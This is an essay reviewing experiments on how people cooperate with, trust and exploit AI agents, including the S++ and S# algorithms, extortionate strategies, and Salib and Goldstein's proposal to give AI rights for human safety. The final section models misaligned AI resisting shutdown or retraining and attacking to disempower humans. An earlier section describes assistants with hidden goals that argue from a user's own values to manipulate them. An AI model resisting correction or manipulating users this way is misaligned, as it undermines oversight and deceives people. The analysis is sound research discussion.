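The selfish agent did worst because it usually agreed to cooperate and then usually defected, so participants came to expect defection. Cooperating earns a player 10 points less than defecting if the partner cooperates, and 30 less if the partner defects. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, the average loss from cooperating is therefore 30 − 20*p* points. After an agreement, this loss was about 24 points with the selfish agent, 19 with a human, 12 with the fair agent and 10 with the cooperative one.

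Participants cooperated less with the cooperative agent than with the fair one, although cooperating with it required the smallest sacrifice and they rated it the most trustworthy partner. So neither the sacrifice nor a lack of trust can explain why participants took the 80 points instead. When Wang and colleagues paid participants for correctly guessing how often others had cooperated, those who had played with the cooperative agent were divided between expecting others to return its generosity and expecting them to exploit it. Those who had played with the fair agent expected more cooperation than any other group, including those with human partners. These expectations were the strongest predictor of whether a participant cooperated.

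Wang and colleagues propose strong reciprocity as the explanation, meaning a willingness to cooperate even at some loss to oneself, but to stop when the other side doesn't cooperate. The fair agent came closest to this pattern. When it broke an agreement, human raters judged that it had mostly done so to avoid a loss or an unequal outcome. A partner like that gives people a reason to treat cooperation as the rule, whereas an unconditional cooperator keeps cooperating however often they defect.

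These results count against the view that people withdraw when goals differ. On that view, the cooperative agent should have received the most cooperation, because it gave the most weight to the participant's payoff. Yet the fair agent, which put its own payoff first, did about as well as a human partner. Participants seem to have rewarded adherence to a norm (keep your word unless you have reason to fear being cheated), and a system can follow that norm without sharing anyone's goals. The selfish agent's goals differed from the participants', but it also broke nearly three quarters of its agreements. Either could have driven people away, so its failure doesn't establish that differing goals were the cause. Separating the two explanations would require a selfish agent that kept its word.

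There are reasons to be cautious about the fair agent's success. Participants guessed how often others cooperated only after they had played, and people who cooperate may assume that others do too. Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises, but these were mainly the fair agents, and something else in their personality could be responsible. More seriously, the sessions in the table that used the fair agent were held in Xi'an and the others in Kunming, so the groups may have differed from the start. Among the other half of the participants, who knew only that their partners might be people or machines, cooperation with the fair agent was 4 points higher than with the cooperative one, a difference that could be due to chance. The selfish agent did significantly worse than the fair one in both halves. The evidence that people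 punish a partner who exploits them is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prefer a fair partner to a generous one.

### Stated values and hidden goals

In the advice experiments, participants could see the advisers' values. Twyman and colleagues printed them beside a photograph, and the advisers in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* expressed theirs in every reply. An assistant that sells coffee machines doesn't have to reveal whose interest it serves, and its stated values may be unrelated to its goal. If people rely more on an adviser that expresses values like their own, a retailer can profit by having its assistant express its customers' values.

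Language models make this easy. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, researchers had a model write four replies to each dilemma, arguing for each of two decisions from each of two competing values. It could argue from friendship both for going to the party and for staying at home. Human annotators confirmed that readers could recognise each reply's recommendation and the value behind it. An assistant that knew what a shopper cared about could argue for either coffee machine in the same way. The most popular adviser in the experiment used people's own values to argue against the decision those values favoured. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, but a system with misaligned goals would have reason to adopt the same style.

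Defenders of the view can reply that it concerns differences people know about. Someone deceived about an assistant's values hasn't accepted its real goal, and she may well stop using it when she discovers that goal. This is plausible, and the students who gave less weight to advisers with different values are some evidence for it. But those students had two advisers and could shift weight from one to the other without losing anything. A shopper who learns that the maker of B pays the retailer may have no other assistant that knows as much about coffee machines. She would then have to decide whether to discount its advice, check it or do without it. The view doesn't specify how large a difference in goals would make her give up a useful adviser.

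## The view that people hold back from machines whatever their goals

Suppose the shopper questions the retailer's assistant about coffee machines for half an hour and then buys one for less from another shop. She might be embarrassed to do that to a salesman who works on commission, but probably not to a chatbot. On this view, she would be just as inconsiderate to an assistant built only to help her, because it too would be a machine.

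Studies often find that people treat machines less generously and helpfully than they treat other people, a pattern called the machine penalty. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) found this penalty overall across 162 studies that compared how people treat artificial and human partners in matched situations. People might behave this way because machines behave worse, because they expect machines to behave worse, or because they feel they owe a machine less than they owe a person. The view can be right only if some of the penalty comes from this weaker sense of obligation, since otherwise the penalty would disappear with a machine that everyone knew to be benevolent.

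### A bot that kept people cooperating

In the experiment mentioned earlier, reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada to each play at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. Half played with another person and half with a bot running S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about whether their partner was a human or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

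Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. The difference arose mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the game, while cooperation with bots stayed steady. But telling people that they were playing with a bot lowered their cooperation by about ten percentage points, which more than cancelled this advantage. People who knew they were playing with a bot cooperated less at first than human pairs did, and the gap closed only because the human pairs were cooperating less by the end.

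These bots ran the same algorithm as the ones presented as human, so any difference came from how participants responded to the label. The label had no significant effect in the first round. In the second, the odds of cooperating were about 1.6 times as high with a supposed human as with a supposed bot that had made the same first move. This delay suggests that people were less inclined to return a bot's cooperation. If they had simply expected bots to defect, they should have cooperated less with them from the first round. Even so, in both the second and third rounds, a single cooperative move by the partner raised the odds of cooperation more than being described as human did.

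People cooperated less with supposed bots throughout the fifty rounds of the game, and the gap did not narrow significantly. Another 190 participants were told that their partner was a bot, but that the data suggested they would do better to treat it like a human. They behaved much like those who had received no such advice. Ignoring it probably lost them money, because people who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more.

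### Expecting cooperation and defecting anyway

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked American participants what they expected their partner to do, to find out whether people distrust machines or feel they owe them less. Each participant played one game once, with either a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as human players had in the same role, and participants read that its developers were designing it to reason much as people do.

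In one version of the trust game, the first player can either stop at once, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then either gives both of them 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first with nothing. She knows that her partner has already taken a risk on her, so she has no reason to fear being cheated. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when their partner was human, but only 34% did when it was an AI. Yet beforehand they had been about as likely to expect cooperation from an AI as from a human.

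Karpus and colleagues call this algorithm exploitation, meaning that people are more willing to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative person. The table shows the results of four games, starting with the payoffs to a participant whose partner cooperates.

| Game and role | Points for cooperating | Points for defecting | Expected a human / an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human / an AI |
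|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 70 | 100 | 79% / 83% | 75% / 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 70 | 100 | 59% / 51% | 49% / 36% |
| Chicken | 70 | 100 | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% |
| Trust game, first player | 70 | 30 | 56% / 55% | 74% / 78% |
| Stag Hunt | 100 | 50 | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% |

People trusted the AI in the sense used here. They did not expect significantly less cooperation from an AI than from a human in any of these games, and as first players in the trust game they were as willing to make themselves vulnerable to an AI as to a person. They cooperated significantly less with the AI only in the first three rows, where defecting against a cooperative partner earned them more.

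Stag Hunt also tested whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. A player who defected against a cooperative partner would get 50 points and leave the partner with zero, but would earn 50 points less than by cooperating. Few participants made that choice, and the rate did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. Participants seem to have wanted to earn money rather than to beat their partner.

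In another game, the partner took a risk that could not earn it anything extra, so taking it was purely an act of kindness. Participants could then split $2 equally with the partner or keep it all. They split it with 43% of human partners and 22% of AI partners. Those who kept it all felt less guilty when the partner was an AI.

Ordinary prejudice against outsiders doesn't explain these results well. People do cooperate less with members of other groups, but earlier research suggests this is because they expect less cooperation in return. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may repay a partner's cooperation because they see it as a sacrifice, and may think that a machine following its programming gives nothing up. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, people would be reluctant to reciprocate even with a perfectly benevolent machine, because they would see its benevolence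 as part of its design.

### Japan and the United States

The penalty varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares how 600 people in Japan and 604 of the earlier American participants played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In Japan, 66% of second players in the trust game cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI, a much smaller gap than among the Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated almost equally often with humans (41%) and AIs (42%).

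These results don't show that people in Japan never exploit machines. Among the Japanese participants who could exploit their partner, or thought they could, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The difference was not significant, but a study of this size had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference that small. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, at least in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference between the countries was not significant.

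The researchers also asked people how guilty they felt, from 0 to 6, after defecting against a partner who had cooperated. Americans averaged 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants averaged 2.5 after exploiting an AI, and felt about as guilty after exploiting a human. Perhaps people in Japan exploit machines less because they would feel worse about it. But only people who had already defected rated their guilt, so the scores can't show that guilt stopped anyone else from defecting.

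This variation counts against any claim that people hold back from machines simply because they are machines. If that were so, the penalty should have been similar in both countries. But the variation doesn't show that the AI's goals determine how people treat it, because the AI was described the same way in both countries. Karpus and colleagues mention earlier evidence that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to believe that robots can have emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may have been more ready to imagine a human who would gain or lose from the AI's score.

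### Who receives the machine's earnings

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) examined the instructions for 160 experiments and found that 132 did not explain what happened to the machine's earnings, which left participants free to assume what they liked. In the comparison of Japan and the United States, the AI's points benefited nobody, so a participant who left it with nothing may have reasoned, correctly, that she was hurting no one. Some of the machine penalty could just be a reluctance to give up money that would benefit nobody.

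Von Schenk and colleagues tested this with 1,198 American participants, some of whom only received money. The others made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner, one better for themselves and one better for the partner. In one version, the partner was passive. In the other, the partner first decided whether to let the participant choose, which could be a kind or an unkind move. The table shows how often participants chose the more generous division.

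| Partner | Who received the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 30% |
| Machine | Another participant, not otherwise involved | 24% |
| Machine | The programmer, for a research budget | 24% |
| Machine | Participants were not told | 14% |
| Machine | The machine, so in effect nobody | 13% |
| Machine | Explicitly nobody | 9% |

The researchers also estimated how much weight people put on the partner's earnings. In their model, a person values an outcome at (1 − *w*) times her own earnings plus *w* times her partner's, so she will give up to *w*/(1 − *w*) pounds to raise her partner's earnings by £1. For participants who were ahead of a human partner, *w* was 0.35, so they would give up a little over 50 pence. If the partner was a machine earning for a person, *w* was about 0.25 and they would give up a little over 30 pence. If no person received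 the machine's earnings, or if participants weren't told, *w* was close to zero.

Reciprocity followed a similar pattern. People put extra weight on the earnings of a human partner who had treated them kindly, and did much the same for a machine whose earnings went to a person. They did not reciprocate with machines when no person benefited or when they were not told who did.

People without that information may have chosen to believe that nobody received the machine's money, because this belief makes it easier to keep more for oneself. After making their choices, 42% of them said that nobody received it. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 people who had no choices to make, and only 18% of them thought so. Outside the laboratory, the money usually goes to a company, but customers may forget that just as easily.

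*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) found that people playing a prisoner's dilemma sometimes cooperated less with an artificial agent than with a human partner, even though the agent played as a human would and on behalf of a human. People were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human in single-round games, but less likely to in games with a fixed number of rounds. They were also more likely to defect while expecting the agent to cooperate, even though a person stood to lose.

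The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people treat a machine better if a person receives its earnings than if nobody does. The Spanish study compared a human partner with a machine whose earnings went to a person. A human beneficiary could lead people to treat a machine better, but still not as well as they treat a human partner. Von Schenk and colleagues also found that people were somewhat less generous to a person behind a machine than to one they dealt with directly.

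This doesn't explain why their participants reciprocated equally with both, but repetition might. Participants in the 2023 study didn't learn any results between choices, so they had no reason to worry about how their partner would react. In a repeated game, exploiting a partner is worthwhile only if the partner doesn't retaliate too much. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier ($3 each for cooperating, $1 each for defecting, $5 for defecting alone), a player who exploits a cooperative partner gains $2 at once and loses $2 in each round of mutual defection that follows. She comes out ahead if she expects fewer than one such round on average. If people expect a machine to be more forgiving than a person, they will exploit it more in repeated games but not in single rounds, as the Spanish participants did, though nobody has shown that this is the reason.

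Other evidence suggests that people sometimes hold back from a machine even when it acts for a person. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes research led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz on language models that act on behalf of another person. People showed less trust when they knew an AI was involved, but behaved normally when they weren't sure. In follow-up experiments to *Algorithm exploitation*, some participants read that the AI earned money for an institution, and they still exploited it in the trust game. People may feel less obligation to an institution than to a particular person.

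Knowing that someone benefits from a machine can make people more willing to cooperate with it and less willing to rely on it. For example, a retailer could try to make customers more considerate by reminding them that people earn a living from what its assistant sells, but the reminder would also give them a reason to doubt the assistant's advice about coffee machines.

### Why better goals may not restore cooperation

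Giving an AI better goals, and proving that it has them, would help if people defected because they feared that it would exploit them, but not if they already expected it to cooperate and defected anyway. The second player in the trust game knows that the AI has cooperated, and faces the same choice between 70 points and 100 whatever the AI's goals are.

Making an AI reliably benevolent can even increase the temptation to exploit it. In the game of Chicken, each player earns 70 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 100 and the cooperator 20. A player who thinks her partner will cooperate with probability *p* expects 70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) points from cooperating and 100*p* from defecting. Defecting earns more on average when *p* is above 0.4. She expects to earn 15 points more by defecting if she thinks her partner is 70% likely to cooperate,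 and 30 more if she is certain that it will.

Drivers face a similar choice when two cars approach a narrow stretch of road. A driver who pushes on risks a standoff with another human driver, but not with a driverless car that the driver knows will always give way. Karpus and colleagues warn that people may become more willing to exploit AI systems if companies and lawmakers advertise them as benevolent by default. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this warning, since participants cooperated less with the agent that never broke an agreement than with a fair agent that sometimes did.

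The problem arises only when people can gain by exploiting a partner. In Stag Hunt, where people did best by returning cooperation, they cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person. We also can't infer much about reliance from the machine penalty, because the shopper can follow good advice without feeling that she owes the assistant anything. Giving an AI better goals may therefore do more to get people to rely on its advice than to get them to give way to the cars it drives.

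### The partner's conduct and the effect of experience

None of these experiments shows that being a machine matters more than having the wrong goals. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues varied the label, Karpus and colleagues varied whether the partner was human, and von Schenk and colleagues varied who received the money. When researchers have varied a machine's goals, people have responded to the difference, at least when it affected how the machine played. Wang and colleagues found that the penalty was largely absent for fair agents but not for selfish ones.

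Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) compared human opponents with two kinds of learning algorithm, one that imitated people and one that maximised its profit, in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. How much people cooperated depended on both the type of opponent and its strategy. A partner's label as human or AI may matter less when people can't tell which partner did what. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), where people received only anonymous feedback about their group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the partners' labels did not.

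The claim that people hold back from machines "whatever their goals" is too strong if it means that goals make no difference. The evidence better supports the view that people respond to how a machine behaves, but hold back more than they would from a person who behaved the same way. A machine that behaves well enough can make up for this difference, as the S++ bots nearly did by the end of the game.

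Experience may also weaken the penalty, as some experiments with mixed groups suggest. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran their sessions in late 2017 and early 2018, and both studies by Karpus and colleagues used data from 2021 or earlier. Few of those participants could have had much practice with conversational AI, which many people now use every day. Playing fifty rounds with one silent bot is a poor substitute for years of dealing with many systems.

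But experience could also teach people that they can exploit machines without consequences, and machines that learn from people may cooperate less in return. The S++ algorithm had a target for its own earnings, which started at what it would get from mutual cooperation and fell when its partner defected. People defected more when they knew they were playing with a bot, so the target fell further, which made the algorithm less likely to try to establish mutual cooperation. People's initial reluctance to cooperate could therefore make even a cooperative machine less cooperative over time, which would seem to justify it.

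Rewards and punishments may do more to get people to cooperate with machines than waiting for their attitudes to change. Yasseri and colleagues describe experiments in which such incentives reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines. A person who feels no obligation to a machine may still cooperate with it if she would lose something by exploiting it.

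## The view that incentives can sustain cooperation without shared goals

A café owner wants to pay little for coffee beans, and her supplier wants to charge a lot. The supplier still delivers good beans every week and she pays the bill, because each would lose more in future business than they could gain by cheating. On this view, people can cooperate with an AI in the same way. They don't need to share its goals or trust its motives, as long as both sides expect to deal with each other again and each can penalize the other for cheating.

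This would also explain part of the machine penalty, since the people who exploited an AI in the single-round trust game had no reason to fear a response.

### How long a relationship has to last

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays $3 each, mutual defection pays $1 each, and a lone defector gets $5. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

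A player who keeps cooperating expects to earn $3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). If she defects now, she gets $5 at once and $1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is at least as good if 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, she expects $30 from cooperating and $14 from defecting. If *d* is 0.3, she expects about $4.30 from cooperating and $5.40 from defecting.

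This calculation includes only her own payoffs. She doesn't have to care what her partner earns or know what he wants, as long as she can predict how he will respond. His threat is also credible, because once both players expect defection, cooperating alone would earn him nothing.

Milder responses to cheating need a longer future to deter it. A partner who plays tit-for-tat copies her last move. If she cheats once and then goes back to cooperating, she earns $5 and then nothing, instead of $3 twice. She gains nothing by cheating this way if 5 ≤ 3 + 3*d*, that is, if *d* is at least two thirds.

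Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two players who each expect the other to defect forever will both defect, however long the game lasts. Cooperation can also fail when both players know which round is last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

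Cheating must also be noticeable. Suppose the partner notices a defection with probability *q*. Defecting gains the player $2 now. If the partner notices and the game continues, she loses $2 in each later round, so her average loss is *dq* × 2/(1 − *d*). Cooperating is worthwhile if *q* is at least (1 − *d*)/*d*. When *d* is 0.9, this is only one in nine, so in a long relationship even a small chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating. But the shopper whose assistant steers her to coffee machine B never notices, so *q* is zero, and the retailer has no reason to stop even if she might return next year.

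### An algorithm that cooperates for its own benefit

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could establish cooperation with partners whose interests partly conflict with its own. They compared 25 existing algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science on 144 types of two-player game in which each player has two options. The algorithms played one another for 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. They measured success in six ways, including average earnings, worst-case earnings and how well an algorithm survived in a population where successful ones spread. Only S++, the algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used in their bots, ranked first or second on every measure at all three game lengths. A version of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not consistently in other games.

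S++ first computes a set of strategies from the game's payoffs. Most of them aim at a compromise between the players. In the prisoner's dilemma above, for example, the players could both cooperate and earn $3 each, one could always exploit the other for $5, or they could alternate between these two outcomes, so that one averages $4 and the other $1.50. S++ selects five compromises and prepares two strategies for each. One follows the compromise, and the other also punishes a partner who departs from it, until the partner has earned less than it would have by keeping to it.

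S++ uses an earnings target, called its aspiration level, to choose among these strategies. It discards any strategy that could not earn that much, picks one of the rest and follows it for a few rounds. It then moves the aspiration level towards what it earned. For example, if the level was $4 but S++ earned $1, and the old level counts for 90% of the new one, the level falls to $3.70. After enough shortfalls, the level reaches $3 and mutual cooperation becomes an option.

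The algorithm therefore tends to cooperate when exploitation has failed. In the game of Chicken, S++ first played a bullying strategy against a copy of itself and then settled into a fair arrangement. It kept bullying a weaker learning algorithm that gave in. These results are good evidence that cooperation doesn't require shared goals, but they also show that a self-interested machine may cooperate only with partners who can resist it.

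S++ did less well with people. In four games, it and its human partners both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds, although people cooperated no more consistently with each other. Crandall and colleagues then developed S#, a version of S++ that could exchange cheap talk (non-binding messages that are free to send).

S# chooses its messages from a fixed list according to the strategy it is following. If that strategy involves punishment, S# first proposes a plan and threatens to punish any departure from it. It praises a partner who complies and complains about one who doesn't. If the partner gains from breaking the plan, S# announces the punishment, carries it out and then says that it forgives the partner. It also uses the partner's proposals to narrow its own choice of strategies, as long as they could meet its aspiration level. It gives less weight to what partners say if they don't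 follow their own proposals, and it may stop talking to partners who repeatedly ignore its proposals.

The researchers tested S# in three studies, in which 220 participants played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played three games, including Chicken and a prisoner's dilemma, through a computer interface that hid whether their partner was a person or a machine. Without messages, neither pairs of people nor people paired with S# cooperated often. Letting players send non-binding messages, known as cheap talk, doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, for both kinds of pair. Participants rated S# about as highly as human partners for intelligence and clarity of intentions, and they judged it to be human about as often as they did real people, even though it sent more threatening and hateful messages and less praise than people did.

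Free messages can matter even if incentives explain cooperation. They don't change anyone's payoffs, but a repeated game usually allows many stable arrangements, and messages help players agree on one quickly. S# also tended to do what it said it would and to keep cooperating once cooperation was established. Many participants did neither, and those who broke off cooperation almost always earned less as a result. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if the people had kept their promises and stuck to cooperation.

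These studies varied the partner and whether players could send messages, but not the machine's goals. S# always sought high payoffs for itself, but it was honest about its plans, so its success shows how people respond to a self-interested machine that is predictable and keeps its word. The experiment by Wang and colleagues didn't test this combination, because its selfish agent broke most of its agreements. However, participants didn't know that S# was a machine, and people cooperated less with S++ bots when researchers identified them as bots. People might therefore cooperate less with S# if they knew what it was.

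### A robot that kept the better share

In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) tested S# with people who could see that their partner was a machine. S# controlled a robot called Tibor in a game where the players' interests partly conflicted. In each of 15 rounds, the two players took turns choosing from nine blocks until each had three. A valid set, such as three blocks of the same shape, earned the sum of the values printed on the blocks, while an invalid set lost money. The players could earn the most together by alternating who collected the squares, the most valuable blocks, from round to round, but a player who let the other go first risked getting nothing in return. They could also settle for less valuable sets that didn't require alternating.

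Among 20 pairs of people, those who could talk earned an average of $1.08 each per round, and those who couldn't earned 67 cents. None of the silent pairs took turns with the squares. Silent pairs of S# programs often did, because S# starts with a high aspiration level and ignores safe but less profitable arrangements until riskier ones have failed.

This difference caused trouble when 45 people played against Tibor. When the robot gave no signals, the players cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. Cooperation more than doubled when the robot announced its plans, expressed emotions, or did both. Announcing its plans raised participants' average earnings from 46 to 76 cents a round and the robot's from 76 cents to $1.04. The effect of emotional expression alone is harder to attribute to incentives. Tibor's face and comments may have helped people predict its next move, since they reflected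 the algorithm's internal state, or people may simply have found the robot more pleasant to play with.

To test whether people were reacting to the robot itself, the researchers had ten more participants play in silence against a person who was secretly following S#'s instructions. The results were similar to those with the silent robot. These pairs fought more than ordinary pairs of people, and participants earned about half as much as they would have with an ordinary partner. Whiting and colleagues conclude that the robot's strategy was probably a bigger obstacle than its being a robot. Ten participants are too few to rule out some effect of the robot's identity, but the result suggests that people hold back partly because machines play in unfamiliar ways.

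Cooperation with Tibor was also unequal. In 12 of the 22 games in which the robot could announce its plans, it proposed at least once that it always get the squares, whereas participants made the equivalent proposal in four. Across all conditions, Tibor earned 90 cents a round and its partners 61 cents. Both did better by cooperating than by fighting, but incentives strong enough to produce cooperation don't determine how the players divide the gains.

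### Programs that extort cooperation

A player can even use incentives to make a partner accept a bad deal. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that some strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma are extortionate, meaning that they make full cooperation the partner's most profitable choice while ensuring that the extortioner gains more from it.

One such program never cooperates after its partner has defected. It cooperates with probability 0.692 after both players cooperated, and with probability 0.538 after it exploited a cooperative partner. Against a partner who always cooperates, it cooperates in a share *c* of rounds, where *c* = 0.692*c* + 0.538(1 − *c*), so *c* is about 0.64. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the partner earns 3*c*, or about 1.9 points a round, and the program earns about 3.7. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1 point a round. By always cooperating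 rather than defecting, the partner nearly doubles its own earnings, but the program gains three times as many points as the partner does.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people would give in to extortion. Sixty students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a program, half against an extortionate one and half against a generous one. The generous programs always cooperated after their partner cooperated and sometimes after their partner defected. Full cooperation was the most profitable choice for participants in both groups, and the financial incentives to cooperate were similar. Participants earned 30 cents each round for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, according to the later reanalysis *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. If only one player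 defected, the defector earned 50 cents and the other player nothing. Participants knew that they would face the same opponent for many rounds, but not that it was a computer.

Participants cooperated in 68% of rounds with the generous programs and 34% with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of those playing extortionate programs didn't cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous ones. Against the more extortionate version, a 10% drop in cooperation cost participants about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned about 18% more than the extortionate ones.

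People responded to cheating even when it cost them money, which supports the incentive view because it makes their threats more credible than self-interest alone would suggest. But the result also weakens that view, because the incentive to cooperate was not enough to make people do it. They wanted a fair division too, and more than half said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

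People seem to insist less on fairness when they know they are dealing with a machine. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the test with 256 students in groups of 32. They varied whether the program was extortionate or generous, whether participants knew it was a computer, and whether the game lasted 60 or 500 rounds. The generous program earned more whenever participants didn't know they were playing a computer. When they did know, the two programs did equally well over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortionate program earned 2.9 points a round and the generous one earned 2.3.

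In the long game, participants who knew they were playing a computer cooperated in 68% of rounds with the extortionate program and 65% with the generous one. Their cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. By the final 60 rounds, that program averaged 3.1 points, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people needed time to learn how the program responded and felt less need to demand fairness from a machine. People usually cooperate less with machines, a tendency called the machine penalty, but here knowing that the partner was a machine left them more open to exploitation.

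This experiment is among the closest tests of whether people cooperate with a reliable system whose goals are misaligned with theirs. The extortionate program followed a fixed rule, so participants could learn to predict its average behaviour, though not its individual moves. They then cooperated with it even though it consistently took most of the gains. They didn't need to trust it beyond that predictability, and their cooperation isn't evidence that the relationship was as good for them as a fair one would have been.

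Other experiments between people show when extortion works. In D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, people managed to extort a larger share only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In other games, their attempts destroyed cooperation. Having more power than the other player also helps extortion succeed. In one version of the game in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 13 of the 29 more powerful players extorted their partners. They earned 27 cents a round, while those who didn't extort earned 22. The extortioners' partners earned 16 cents instead of 22, but still cooperated more often than the extortioners did.

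A payment from outside the relationship can also make punishment ineffective. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes players who could earn an extra €10 for being more competitive. Their partners punished them by defecting, and these players earned less in the game itself than generous players did. But the bonus more than made up the difference, and they didn't become more cooperative. A retailer is in a similar position if the maker of B pays it enough per sale to make up for the customers it loses.

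### Trade with misaligned AI

These games involve small sums and programs that can only cooperate or defect. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply similar reasoning to future AI systems that can make and carry out long-term plans about as well as people, and whose goals partly conflict with human goals. They argue that the law could give both sides a reason to cooperate by letting these systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage.

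Under current law, a company owns its AI system and can shut it down or retrain it if the company doesn't want the system's goals. A capable system would then have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to stop it first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. Each side can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, and the game can't be repeated because an attack ends the relationship.

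The two sides could promise not to attack each other, but no court could enforce the promise after one of them had destroyed or disempowered the other. Courts could enforce smaller deals. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power for its own purposes. Without enforcement, such a deal is another prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, since each side would like to receive what it was promised without delivering what it owes. If a side that breaks the deal must pay damages, both sides get 2 when only one of them breaks it. Each side then does better by keeping the deal, whatever the other does.

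A single trade earns each side only 3, far less than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack, but after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than 5,000. A side that attacked would give up everything it could earn from further trade. An AI must also be able to keep what it earns, which is why Salib and Goldstein include property rights. Without the right to sue over deliberate damage, people could force it into deals by threatening such damage. They think that a right not to be switched off would help much less, because it would burden people and give them little reason to go on respecting it. Rights to trade would also give an AI something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

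Supporters of this view cite research on people as evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but they may not predict how trade would affect a far more capable AI, because the groups involved had similar abilities and needed many of the same things.

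The model also depends heavily on how long trade lasts. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower weight a trader gives to later gains because they are distant or may never arrive, writing that including it would generally just require more trades. The repeated-game formula suggests that discounting could matter more. If each trade leads to another with probability *d*, a series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.999 the series is worth 3,000, and attacking is still the better choice. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are only illustrative, but trade would have to be very durable or very valuable to outweigh the chance to take everything.

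Even if trade is worth more than 5,000, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too, and nothing by trying to trade. Trade therefore still depends on each side confidently predicting that the other will choose it. This doesn't require shared goals, and Salib and Goldstein argue that known legal rules would help both sides form the same expectation.

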